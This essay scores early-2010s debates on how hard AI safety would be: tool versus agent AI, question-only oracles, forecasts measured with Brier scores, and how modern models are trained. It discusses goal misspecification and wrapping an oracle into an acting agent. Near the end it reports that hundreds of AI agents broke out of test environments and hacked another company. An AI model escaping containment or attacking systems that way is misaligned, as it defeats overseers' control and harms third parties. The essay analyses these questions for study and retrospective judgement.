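# Early 2010s claims about how hard AI safety would be, scored against what happened

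## The debate of 2011 to 2013 and the people in it

Between 2011 and 2013, six people argued on the record about how hard it would be to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Four of their disagreements were factual: whether anyone could build a machine that only answers questions, whether people could inspect such a machine's reasoning, whether AI would speed up AI research before reaching human level, and whether people with influence would support safety efforts. Nobody could settle these points at the time, but today there are systems to check them against. Several of the six have since run or funded the work they were arguing about.

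The debate began when GiveWell, a charity evaluator, kept getting requests to look at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's two heads, could hardly judge whether a donation to the institute would do any good without first forming a view of what advanced AI would be like.

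### The case for Friendly AI

Karnofsky (2012) reconstructed the institute's argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It begins with the chance that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 to 100 years. The debaters used that term for AI that matches or exceeds people across all intellectual tasks, and often had something far stronger than people in mind. In this argument, an AGI would probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and would choose the actions it expected to lead to the highest number. It would be too powerful for anyone to stop. Human values are a tiny subset of the things it could pursue, so unless its designers took great care, it would essentially wipe out humanity while pursuing something else. The institute wanted a theory of how to build "Friendly AI", its name for an advanced AI whose goals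 are reliably good for people, before anyone built the other kind.

Yudkowsky later gave an example in a conversation whose transcript MIRI (2014) published. Suppose an AI makes people happy, and its only means of doing so is to make them smile. Its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times and conclude that it is pursuing happiness. Then it becomes able to produce smiling faces directly, and it fills the world with them. The programmers had misread its goal, which never changed. Two other participants, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, thought this AI was strangely designed, with a crude goal added to a sophisticated model of people. Yudkowsky estimated that writing down the right goal was only 10 percent of the work, and that the other 90 percent was building an AI that would keep that goal while it rewrote itself.

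The rewriting matters because of the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. A program that writes software better than its makers can improve its own code, and each improved version is better at making the next improvement. The debaters in 2011 used "hard takeoff" to mean an intelligence explosion so fast that people have no time to react. In that case, people would be unable to test a half-right design and fix it later, which helps explain why the institute wanted the theory first.

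Karnofsky thought this made the plan worse. He put the chance that switching on the institute's AI would cause a catastrophe at more than 90 percent, even if the institute had written a proof that the AI was Friendly and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

### Google Maps as a model for AGI

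His alternative came out of an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the institute. It began with a phone call on 10 May 2011 that included Amodei, and continued by email until 24 June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) then published the full exchange online. Tallinn estimated the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison because there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what anyone expected. He also found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. Tallinn gave at least a 10 percent chance of AGI within two decades, which Karnofsky thought reasonable.

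Karnofsky asked why an AGI should *do* anything. If a computer can predict the result of each possible action, its builders can have it report its predictions and leave the acting to people. "Oracle" was the debaters' name for an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares routes to your destination and shows you the best one but doesn't drive the car. If you dislike the route, you can change the settings and see another.

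He even wrote a few lines of code for such a "Google Maps AGI". In mathematical shorthand, the program looks for

the action *a* that makes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) as large as possible,

where *D* is a fixed body of data, *f* is a function that predicts what would follow from an action, and *U* scores the predicted outcome against what the user asked for. The program tries each action in turn, keeps the best so far, prints the winner and stops. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these parts was supposed to be dangerous. Tallinn pointed to *f*. A function that predicts the world better than any person can is already most of an AGI, so putting it in a single line hides every difficulty under that line. Tallinn also brought in a classification from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was then writing a book on the subject: oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended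 mandate to operate in the world. It would be rather trivial, Tallinn thought, to turn the first into either of the others with a short "master" program that keeps querying the predictor and acts on what comes back.

A year later Karnofsky went public with the critique already quoted, in which GiveWell declined to recommend the institute. It turned the Google Maps idea into a general distinction between two kinds of program. Both start by calculating which action would do most for some goal, given the data at hand. A "tool" then summarises the calculation for a person: what the action is, what it would probably lead to, what the other good options are. An "agent" has a different second step, which Karnofsky wrote as "Execute Action A". Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to write, and nearly all existing software, he pointed out, could run as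 a tool. The phrase Tool AI comes from this passage. (Agent has since come to mean, more broadly, a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal.)

In May 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that he thought of the Google Maps AGI as a form of Oracle, but by May 2012 he insisted that a Tool AI was different. The institute's writings described an Oracle as an agent with wants of its own that people would have to contain. A tool, in his view, has no wants and so no reason to deceive anyone about its results. He also expected it to give people a clear view of its reasoning, and to be so useful for research on Friendly AI that it would make all earlier work on the subject pointless. His argument depends on these properties occurring together, but a system might well only answer questions and still be impossible to read.

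Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had seen a draft and conceded that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He put the point about tools in the second group. By September 2012 both he and Yudkowsky had posted replies, and Yudkowsky's dealt only with Tool AI. He argued that the idea sounds simple in English but becomes alarming when one tries to specify it, because a program that selects both plans and how to explain them to a person is partly optimising what that person believes. He concluded that Tool AI would need the same specialists as Friendly AI and would not avoid the problem.

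### The meeting of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky arranged for the two sides to meet. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser came from MIRI. Karnofsky came with Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science and the participant closest to working AI research. MIRI's summary (2014) lists their disagreements, four of which correspond to the questions above.

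| Question | Yudkowsky's opponents | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that only answers questions | Amodei and Steinhardt: relatively plausible | Really hard |
| Inspecting its internal state | Amodei and Steinhardt: should not be too hard | Often opaque at first, partly transparent only later |
| AI below human level speeding up AI research | Steinhardt: no huge impact | A very powerful AGI will come about partly by optimising itself |
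| Getting people to rally behind safety | Karnofsky and Amodei: relatively easy | Hard |

It is fair to hold the participants to these statements because they approved them. Steinhardt wrote the first version, Yudkowsky thought it put his views badly and supplied his own wording, and Muehlhauser circulated the result until everyone was content. The statements are also very short, and in the entries on AI research, Steinhardt was talking about AI weaker than people, while Yudkowsky answered about very powerful AI. The transcript fills in much of what is missing, though MIRI edited and paraphrased that too.

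The sides were less clearly divided than the table suggests. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was even harder than Yudkowsky did, so hard that nobody had a chance without much better AI tools. This is in tension with Steinhardt's view that such tools would not do much for AI research itself. Yudkowsky granted that he might be wrong, and said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because people found it easier than he thought to see inside these systems. Amodei replied that the whole argument seemed to depend on this point. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) covers a further meeting on 16 January of that year.

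### Where the participants went

Karnofsky co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, which has been among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he now works at the AI company Anthropic and helps design its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about managing the risks of its models. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical forum post, recounts that he and other researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and started Anthropic in 2021, saying that they would put safety first. In a hostile column, *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) put the company's planned stock-market flotation at a trillion dollars.

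Tallinn backed both camps. He had given money to Yudkowsky's work, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first big investment round, of $124 million, according to 虎嗅网's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a polemical Chinese history of the company. According to the same article, Amodei advised Open Philanthropy before he joined OpenAI, and Karnofsky married Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic.

Yudkowsky stayed at MIRI and grew gloomier. He co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that called human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out the following month. Muehlhauser later moved to Open Philanthropy, and Steinhardt joined the faculty at Berkeley.

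The people who had thought the problem more manageable in 2013 went on to build the systems against which their claims can now be tested. They know these systems better than almost anyone, but they also have a stake in how the systems are judged. Karnofsky, for example, was an Anthropic employee when he told Wiblin, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that safety work had gone from frustrating theory to plenty of concrete tasks.

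### What AI could do in 2013

AI could do very little then by present standards. Karnofsky's examples of the AI of 2012, besides Google's search and maps, were Siri, the phone assistant; Watson, the IBM system that had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*; and Rybka, a chess program. Each did one thing. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky's usual example of a learning system was one that recognises cats. Steinhardt mentioned a program that had learned to play *Super Mario* by trial and error, and research in which a computer inferred what a driver cared about by observing the person's driving. People had to tell the driving system in advance which parts of the scene were road and which were slippery. Yudkowsky said he would have been very impressed if it had formed the idea of slipperiness by itself.

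Amodei and Steinhardt could point to compilers, code editors and Coq, a program that helps people construct formal proofs, as examples of software that helped programmers. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that software might one day notice someone renaming a batch of variables and offer to rename the rest, perhaps even "before the end of the world". Steinhardt said that inferring a user's sub-goals and tactics was still a really hard problem. Amodei guessed that Google might match the visual abilities of the human brain in 10 or 20 years.

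Late in the discussion, the participants turned to whether AI researchers understood their own creations. Yudkowsky recalled a time when people had celebrated neural networks precisely because nobody knew how they worked. Neural networks are programs, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers. Steinhardt remarked that they were still around. "They're still there but they lost, right?" said Yudkowsky. Steinhardt, taken aback, replied, "No, neural networks are the hottest thing around."

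Steinhardt was right. A year earlier a neural network had won the field's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers were switching over in large numbers. Yudkowsky tried to distinguish the newer "deep belief networks" from the old kind, but Steinhardt called that a rebranding. Yudkowsky then said that the mystique had worn off, and that people in the field now liked methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals. "I agree," said Steinhardt. The two had disagreed about which technology was winning, but neither foresaw that the success of neural networks would leave researchers with systems far harder to understand than the ones they had in 2013.

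### How today's systems are made

The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, and most of their abilities come from training to predict text. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing and computer code and split it into short pieces called tokens. The network reads a stretch of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An automatic procedure then works out which direction to change each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers to reduce the error, and changes them all slightly. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns the rules of grammar and chemistry, which nobody programs in, to the extent that they help it predict text.

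The model produced by this stage continues text, so when given a question, it may answer it or write five more questions, as on an exam. Developers therefore train it further on examples of helpful replies, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For early chatbots, the scores reflected which of two answers people preferred. More recently, developers have relied heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. This training also led models to produce a long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

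The last ingredient is access to tools, in the everyday sense. A model by itself only outputs text. Developers wrap it in an ordinary program that scans the output for commands in an agreed format, such as searching the web or editing a file, runs them, and adds the results to the model's next input. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. The wrapper lets a system that could only answer questions act over many steps. It is often quite short, much like the "master" program in Tallinn's emails.

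None of the six described this recipe. Karnofsky expected the builders of an AGI to work out how human prediction functions and then program a pure version of it on better hardware, and he noted in 2011 that most superhuman programs had come from people writing the right algorithm themselves. Muehlhauser came closer in 2013, when he guessed that the quickest route to AGI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. The difference between Karnofsky's picture and this recipe affects how to read his claims, because his argument for tools depended on programmers being able to separate the calculating step from the acting step in the code. Developers today write the wrapper and can leave it off, but they did not write the computation inside the network, which has no line of code marked *U* to find or change.

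## How to score an old argument fairly

The six debaters made few forecasts that anyone could simply mark right or wrong. Mostly they explained why something seemed hard or easy, and the machines they were discussing did not exist. At the end of his published emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky remarked that they disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would behave. With hindsight, anyone can find both prophetic and foolish sentences in a record like this, so it helps to settle the scoring rules before looking at the evidence.

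### The procedure

1. Quote the claim in its original words and date it.
2. Separate it from the reason that the person gave for it.
3. Fix the test: what would count as true, by what date, and under what conditions.
4. Write down a weak reading (the least the words could reasonably mean) and a strong reading (the most).
5. Note what the other side predicted on the same point.
6. Give the claim one of four scores: held, partly held, failed or not yet testable.
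7. Score the reason separately.

A claim *held* if it came true on the strong reading, and *partly held* if it came true only on the weak one. It *failed* if it came true on neither. It is *not yet testable* if its deadline has not passed or its conditions have not been met.

The first step is to check what was actually said, because people misremember their own arguments. From 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about "FOOM", their word for a sudden intelligence explosion in a single AI. Years later Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex" and can design cars anyway, which hinted that one general design might handle many kinds of task. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a reviewer searched the 700-page record of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex", and found some related remarks but not that argument.

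Scoring the reason separately matters because people are sometimes right by luck. Hanson expected progress in AI to come mainly from more computing power and more accumulated knowledge, and it did. But he also admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, and today's systems aren't based on it. Karnofsky argued for a Google Maps AGI on the grounds that people would program the human method of prediction themselves. That reason failed, but his claim about what the first AGI will be like is still open.

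The fifth step guards against reading a claim so weakly that nobody would have disputed it. In 2011 Karnofsky expected a lot of useful AI to appear before AGI. It has, but Tallinn expected the same, so the outcome gives no reason to trust one of them over the other. The reviewer of the FOOM debate used a good test for this, asking whose view would have left you more surprised by what happened. If one person's view made an outcome 80 percent likely and the other's made it 20 percent likely, and the outcome occurs, the odds that the first view is the better one go up by a factor of 80/20, or four. If both views made it 80 percent likely, the odds don't change.

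### Karnofsky's 90 percent

In May 2012 Karnofsky said there was a greater than 90 percent chance that people in "the relevant future" would regard the institute's concept of "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals as "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant". Few other statements in the debate have both a number and a result that people can now argue about.

The usual way to mark such a number is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

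score = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Somebody who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 every time. The square is there to reward honesty. If the real chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* will score on average

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating your confidence makes your expected score worse, and so does hiding it.

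If we treat Karnofsky's forecast as 0.9, it scores 0.01 if it came true and 0.81 if it did not. He said "over" 90 percent, so 0.9 is the lower limit of his forecast. At 0.99, the scores would be 0.0001 and 0.98. The extra confidence would improve his score by only about 0.01 if he was right and worsen it by 0.17 if he was wrong.

Whether he was right depends on what "the institute's concept" covers. On the weak reading, it means the specific kind of AI the institute wanted to build, with a utility function that its designers had worked out and argued to be safe before switching the AI on. The forecast came true on this reading, because developers don't build AI that way now and their models contain no written utility function to apply the idea to.

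On the strong reading, he meant the whole distinction between an AI whose goals suit people and one whose goals don't. Researchers now call this alignment, and it still seems important. Garfinkel (2022) wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to persuade people to give Yudkowsky's forecasts less weight, but he said in the same post that the risk from misaligned AI might plausibly deserve more attention than any other threat to human survival.

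Karnofsky defined a Friendly utility function as one "reasonably harmonious with what humans want", which would pass as a definition of alignment today if you replaced "utility function" with "AI". There is still a reasonable argument that alignment and Friendliness are different concepts, because people apply "alignment" to chatbots that follow instructions a bit better or worse, whereas the institute thought a small error in the goals would probably be catastrophic. Karnofsky also suggested that Friendliness might come "baked in" to any successful AI project, because programmers judged the intelligence of a program like Siri by how helpful it was. That was a shrewd guess about how developers would train chatbots, since the people scoring the answers reward competence and good behaviour together.

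The claim therefore partly held, but the Brier score requires *o* to be either 0 or 1. Karnofsky wrote about goals in general, so 0 seems closer to his words, which gives him a score of 0.81. A reader who is less sure can average the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by *c*, their confidence that the forecast came true. His expected score is then 0.81 − 0.8*c*, which beats a coin-flipper's 0.25 only when *c* is above 0.7. He could still object that "the relevant future" hasn't arrived, and he set no date by which it had to.

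His main reason was that people knew very little about the course AI would take. He was right about that, since none of the six foresaw how developers would build today's systems. But it is an odd reason for a 90 percent forecast, because knowing so little should lower confidence in any statement about the future. It is a much better reason for another claim in the same post, to which he gave no probability. He wrote that the institute's *theory* would most likely prove irrelevant, and a detailed theory about an unknown kind of machine will probably describe the wrong one.

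### Three conditions joined by "and"

On 24 June 2011 Tallinn tried to summarise Karnofsky's position in one statement. He wrote that Karnofsky was at least 99 percent confident that, barring a disaster such as a nuclear war, three things would all be true: the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, meaning an Oracle that works out plans; it would have no side effects, such as grabbing extra resources or giving manipulative answers; and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at under 10 percent because the statement contained "too many ANDs", and probably under 1 percent once he counted other evidence.

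For any three statements,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*) × P(*C*, given *A* and *B*).

The three factors are probabilities, so their product can't be larger than the smallest of them. For the product to reach 99 percent, each factor must be at least 99 percent, or about 99.7 percent if all three are equal. In particular, the chance that somebody *would* use the planner to make a different kind of AGI has to be below 1 percent. Tallinn had argued a month earlier that competing groups would be under enormous pressure to get the most out of their machines, including in the time spent waiting for a person to respond. Anyone who finds that argument even slightly persuasive would put the overall probability below 99 percent.

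The same arithmetic shows that the number of "ands" proves little by itself. Someone who gives each of the three factors 90 percent gets 73 percent for the whole, and 80 percent each gives 51 percent. A total of 10 percent requires the factors to average about 46 percent, and 1 percent requires about 22 percent. Estimates that low require real doubts about the parts, which Tallinn had. He thought the predictor would be hard to make safe and easy to misuse. The parts also depend on each other. If Karnofsky was right that people would write the predictor themselves as a plain calculation, the first part would almost guarantee the absence of side effects.

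Karnofsky answered that this "isn't exactly my position", but that it might be close enough for the time being. Later that day he added that he thought the most likely future was one in which narrower AI made the institute's work redundant before AGI existed. Another strong possibility was that the whole framework was wrong and the conversation would look silly in 50 years. He thought futures with AGI in the relevant sense were relatively unlikely compared with these two, but among them he gave "most" of the probability to the Google Maps kind. "Most" could mean 60 percent, although two days earlier he had agreed that the first AGI was overwhelmingly likely to be of this kind. The 99 percent figure is Tallinn's, and it would be unfair to attribute it to Karnofsky.

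Karnofsky also pointed out that one can rephrase any prediction as a long string of "ands". One of his three main objections in 2012 was that the institute's scenario required many doubtful things to be true together. Tallinn thought the same about the Google Maps scenario. The fair way to use the argument is to split both views into equally fine steps and ask for a probability at each one, which neither of them did.

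The three-part statement can't be tested yet because it is about the first AGI. Even later, one verdict may well be easier to reach than the other. The whole statement fails if any part fails, but the third part has no deadline, so however long people refrain from using the planner to make another kind of AGI, somebody could still do it the following year. If the statement fails, a forecast of 99 percent will score 0.98 and one of 10 percent will score 0.01.

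### The other numbers

These are the probabilities that the debaters put on record in 2011 and 2012.

| Who and when | Statement | Probability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, May 2011 | People die in an AGI disaster | Double digits, in percent | Open |
| Tallinn, May 2011 | A hard takeoff this century | Double digits, in percent | Open |
| Tallinn, June 2011 | Teams using narrow AI prevent AGI | Well below 50 percent | Open |
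| Tallinn, June 2011 | AGI within two decades | At least 10 percent | Open until June 2031 |
| Tallinn, June 2011 | The three-part Google Maps scenario | Under 10 percent, probably under 1; he attributed 99 or more to Karnofsky | Not yet testable |
| Karnofsky, May 2012 | Catastrophe if the institute launches an AI it believes Friendly | Over 90 percent | Condition never met |
| Karnofsky, May 2012 | "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" come to seem meaningless or unimportant | Over 90 percent | Partly held |

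The table is weak evidence of anyone's skill. Only the last statement has anything like a result, and almost every figure is a bound. "Double digits" covers 10 to 99 percent. Yudkowsky is missing from the table. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in those years, but a number remembered later can't go in the same table as numbers written down at the time.

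Tallinn's forecast of an "at least 10 percent" chance of AGI within two decades expires in June 2031, four and a half years from now. When he gave it, he used AGI to mean a system that does every intellectual task, including programming, better than the best human teams. If that arrives in time, he will get little credit under the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 10 percent would score 0.81 and one of 1 percent would score 0.98, although the first probability is ten times as high. Some scorers prefer −log *p* for rare events, which with natural logarithms gives 2.3 for 10 percent and 4.6 for 1 percent. If AGI doesn't arrive in time, Tallinn will hardly have been wrong either. He argued that a 10 percent chance of something enormous and irreversible is enough to justify acting now, and people can judge that argument before 2031.

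Karnofsky's other 90 percent figure, for the chance of a catastrophe, applied only if the institute built and launched an AGI that it believed Friendly. A reader who remembers only the figure could wrongly conclude that he thought catastrophe more than 90 percent likely, when he considered the whole scenario improbable. The institute never built an AGI of any sort, so we also can't credit him with having been right about the danger of such a launch. The claim has to be scored "not yet testable", and that score will probably never change.

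### Jokes, guesses and memorable lines

The record of the October 2013 meeting needs more careful handling than the emails because it is a conversation in which people were working out what they thought, and Karnofsky and Steinhardt both attached disclaimers to it. Yudkowsky was joking when he said that software might offer to rename a programmer's variables "before the end of the world", so the remark shouldn't be scored as a failed forecast. In the same meeting, he said that neural networks had lost. He meant this as a fact about the field, so it is fair to count it against him.

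How much weight to give the line about neural networks is a separate question. People remember it because it is short and turned out so badly, but it doesn't answer any of the four factual questions. A scorer who starts from the lines everyone remembers will measure how quotable people were instead of how well they answered those questions.

The choice of questions can also tilt the result. MIRI's summary of the meeting lists twelve disagreements, leaving out a couple whose wording the participants could hardly agree on. Some of the twelve are about how to present problems to academics, and one is about whether "Is Terry Schiavo a person" is a natural category, which later events won't settle. (Schiavo was an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over her feeding tube.) Steinhardt also said that approaches based on logic were unlikely to scale up to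 human-level AI. He looks right so far, because the systems that got furthest learn statistical patterns from data. The four questions about Oracles, transparency, AI research and support for safety don't cover that prediction, so adding up those four doesn't fully show who was the better forecaster.

Hindsight also makes good ideas look obvious. By 2026, people who have never heard of the Singularity Institute are familiar with the idea that an AI might pursue something other than what its makers intended. In 2011, Tallinn reported that AI developers he had talked to often weren't aware of the issue. A scorer who gives no credit for claims that now seem banal will undervalue whoever made them first.

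### Earlier attempts at scoring

Several people have tried to judge this period, and their verdicts differ largely because they sampled it differently. Garfinkel picked out bad predictions by Yudkowsky and acknowledged that he was cherry-picking. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and would destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and writing an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

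These are real misses, and Garfinkel saw in them a habit of dramatic overconfidence. But you can't tell how often somebody was wrong from a list of misses, because it leaves out the hits. In a follow-up comment, Garfinkel said he had used the first examples that came to mind and regretted not saying so in the post. He also conceded that he had not properly argued for the post's main conclusion, about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, but he stood by the charge of overconfidence.

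One critic replied in the comments that most people escape such a list only because they never made a big claim, and called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. This seems right as a defence of Yudkowsky's originality, but as Garfinkel answered, it does little to support his probabilities, which matter to people deciding how to spend money. Another commenter pointed out that if AI is 99.99 percent likely to kill everyone, work to prevent other threats to human survival, such as pandemics, loses nearly all its value, because it can only help in one future out of 10,000. If the figure is below 50 percent, that work loses less than half its value.

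The reviewer of the FOOM debate used a better sampling method, taking one long document and looking for every prediction on which there was now strong evidence. This makes it much harder to choose the result in advance. Yudkowsky came out ahead on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before people could copy a human brain into a computer. Hanson came out ahead on whether AI projects could share what they had learned, whether improvements in one would carry over to others, and how important computing power was. Yudkowsky had thought that a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The reviewer gave Hanson a slight overall lead and put the harder cases in a separate group. One of these was whether AI needs the knowledge that people have accumulated, where the answer depended on which evidence one picked. A Go program that learned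 without any human games favoured Yudkowsky, while language models trained on vast amounts of human writing favoured Hanson.

A reader who reviewed that review distinguished forecasters, who predict the future, from astrologers, who write things that people later interpret as correct predictions. The reader suggested that if people still argue about what a prediction meant after the event, it may have been astrology all along. That is a little harsh on people who were trying to describe something new, but it is a good reason to write down both readings before looking at the evidence. Scores also go out of date. When the review was written, no AI could plan over a long period, so the reviewer left open Yudkowsky's claim that a machine able to replace a human researcher would have to be broadly capable. Since then, some systems have become able to plan over long periods.

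Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, judged a whole community instead of particular statements. As a journalist in 2015, he attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and wrote an article worrying that speculation about AI was distracting it from poor people and animals. Eleven years later he called it extremely obvious that he had been wrong. He thought the people he met had been right to be open to the idea that AI might improve quickly and change almost everything. This is persuasive about the general direction, but it can't decide between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, who were both open to that idea in 2011. Matthews also works for the funder that Karnofsky co-founded. In the comments on the 2026 piece, a sceptic raised a separate question: even if these people foresaw how AI would progress, had they made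 it any safer, or would companies have done the same research anyway?

The expert opinion of the day is a poor baseline for scoring a debater, at least on dates. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts' predictions contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. The most common answer, from experts and non-experts alike, was 15 to 25 years away. Tallinn's two decades fall in the middle of that range, although he gave a minimum probability, not a date. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that surveys have another weakness, because people who answer questions about AGI tend to be those who already take it seriously.

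In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) classified predictions by the kind of claim and by what it rested on, and applied the scheme to five famous cases. One was *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose dated predictions are far easier to score than anything in Karnofsky's emails. Another was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early criticism of AI. In *AI prediction case study 2*, they classified it as resting on philosophical arguments, non-expert judgement and the "outside view", which means reasoning from how similar things have gone before. The same labels fit the debate of 2011 to 2013 quite well. Karnofsky argued for tools mainly from the outside view, since nearly all software so far had worked that way. Yudkowsky argued from what a powerful optimiser would have to be like. Karnofsky's argument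 depended on the new kind of software resembling past software, and the resemblance turned out to be weaker than he assumed.

In the summer of 2026, Muehlhauser tried using an AI model as the judge instead. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had just broken out of their test environments and hacked into another company, and he wondered how far the early writers on AI safety had foreseen such events. He gave Anthropic's Claude several documents from before 2015, including the 2013 conversation he had taken part in, and asked how accurate or prescient each one seemed and which of its claims were most clearly wrong. Claude's main finding about the conversation was that Yudkowsky had been both the most wrong and the most prescient participant. Muehlhauser had Claude look for faults in its own assessments, but he did not vet them himself.

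It is a quick way to get through a lot of old text, and he sensibly asked for the errors as well as the successes. But he ran the exercise just after an event that made one side's warnings look good, which is when hindsight is strongest. Claude is also an awkward judge, because Amodei runs the company that makes it and Karnofsky works there. It may also judge people too kindly in general. A commenter on *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* posted an older Claude's largely favourable assessment of the predictions of Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models, and added that Claude seems to like saying nice things about people.

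## Could a machine that only answers questions be built?

In his May 2012 critique, Karnofsky claimed that an AGI could work as a tool and that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He had already said, in emails that he and Tallinn published a year earlier, that it was up to others to explain why AGI must differ from existing software. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the critique, also includes his intuition about how intelligence works. It seemed to him to involve separate steps of considering several actions, scoring each, and only then acting, though he was not highly confident of this.

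At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said that people could "maybe" build a "goal-free oracle", but that it would take 50 years more work than Friendly AI, according to the transcript MIRI published. He expected people and AI systems to build advanced AI together, and he didn't see how a system without goals could help to design itself: "If the AI doesn't have goals, how does it have design goals?" Without that help, people would have to understand a complete mind well enough to write all of it themselves. He didn't think this was impossible, because there was very little that people couldn't do in 200 years, including building a superintelligence that didn't believe in a number between 16 and 18. But he said that somebody would build something more dangerous first.

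Steinhardt tried to pin down the disagreement with a hypothetical system that understands English as well as people do. It turns a question into a formula of logic and probability, looks up the answer in a big database and returns it. Steinhardt thought Amodei would find such a system quite plausible, while Yudkowsky would say that understanding English that well comes with extra reasoning that would make the system pursue goals. Steinhardt thought a Tool AI was subtler to get right than Amodei believed, but less impossible than Yudkowsky believed.

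The academics Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways of controlling an Oracle in *Thinking inside the box* and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky complained that they, like the institute, had assumed an Oracle is an agent trapped in a box.

### The missing parts of Karnofsky's program

Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI" is built around a loop that predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, then keeps the action with the best score. Before the loop, the program turns what the user typed into a scoring rule, using "a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". After the loop, it breaks the winning action into parts and displays the predicted results at different times. Karnofsky thought that only the predictor had to do anything that people and computers couldn't already do in 2011.

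In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky listed four parts that Karnofsky had left unexplained: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan, and explaining it. He called them "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they worked.

A commenter on the repost mocked the first part with a story in which a user asks the program for peace on earth, and it offers to achieve this if the user presses Enter. Two years later, only crickets are left. Karnofsky would reply that the display would have shown this outcome, so nobody would have pressed Enter. But then the user's safety depends on the fourth part, the display, and on the user reading it carefully.

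Yudkowsky's more interesting objection was to the world model, which Karnofsky expected people to copy from the brain. Yudkowsky doubted that the brain has a single method of prediction, and used the Rubik's Cube as an example. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can do this with inborn planning ability alone, so people studied the puzzle's structure and invented software that works differently from their own minds. A machine that plans better than humanity would also have to do original research and write its own programs.

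The third part, finding a plan, is where the code breaks down most plainly. Karnofsky's loop goes through "all possible actions". Suppose that an action is a written plan of 1,000 words, and that the program knows 50,000 words. The number of possible plans is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹,

and no computer will ever go through them. Even ordinary route planners don't check every route. They use shortcuts to pick out promising ones, so the program's answer depends partly on what the user asked for and partly on which plans the shortcuts happen to find. Karnofsky's code contains only the first of these influences.

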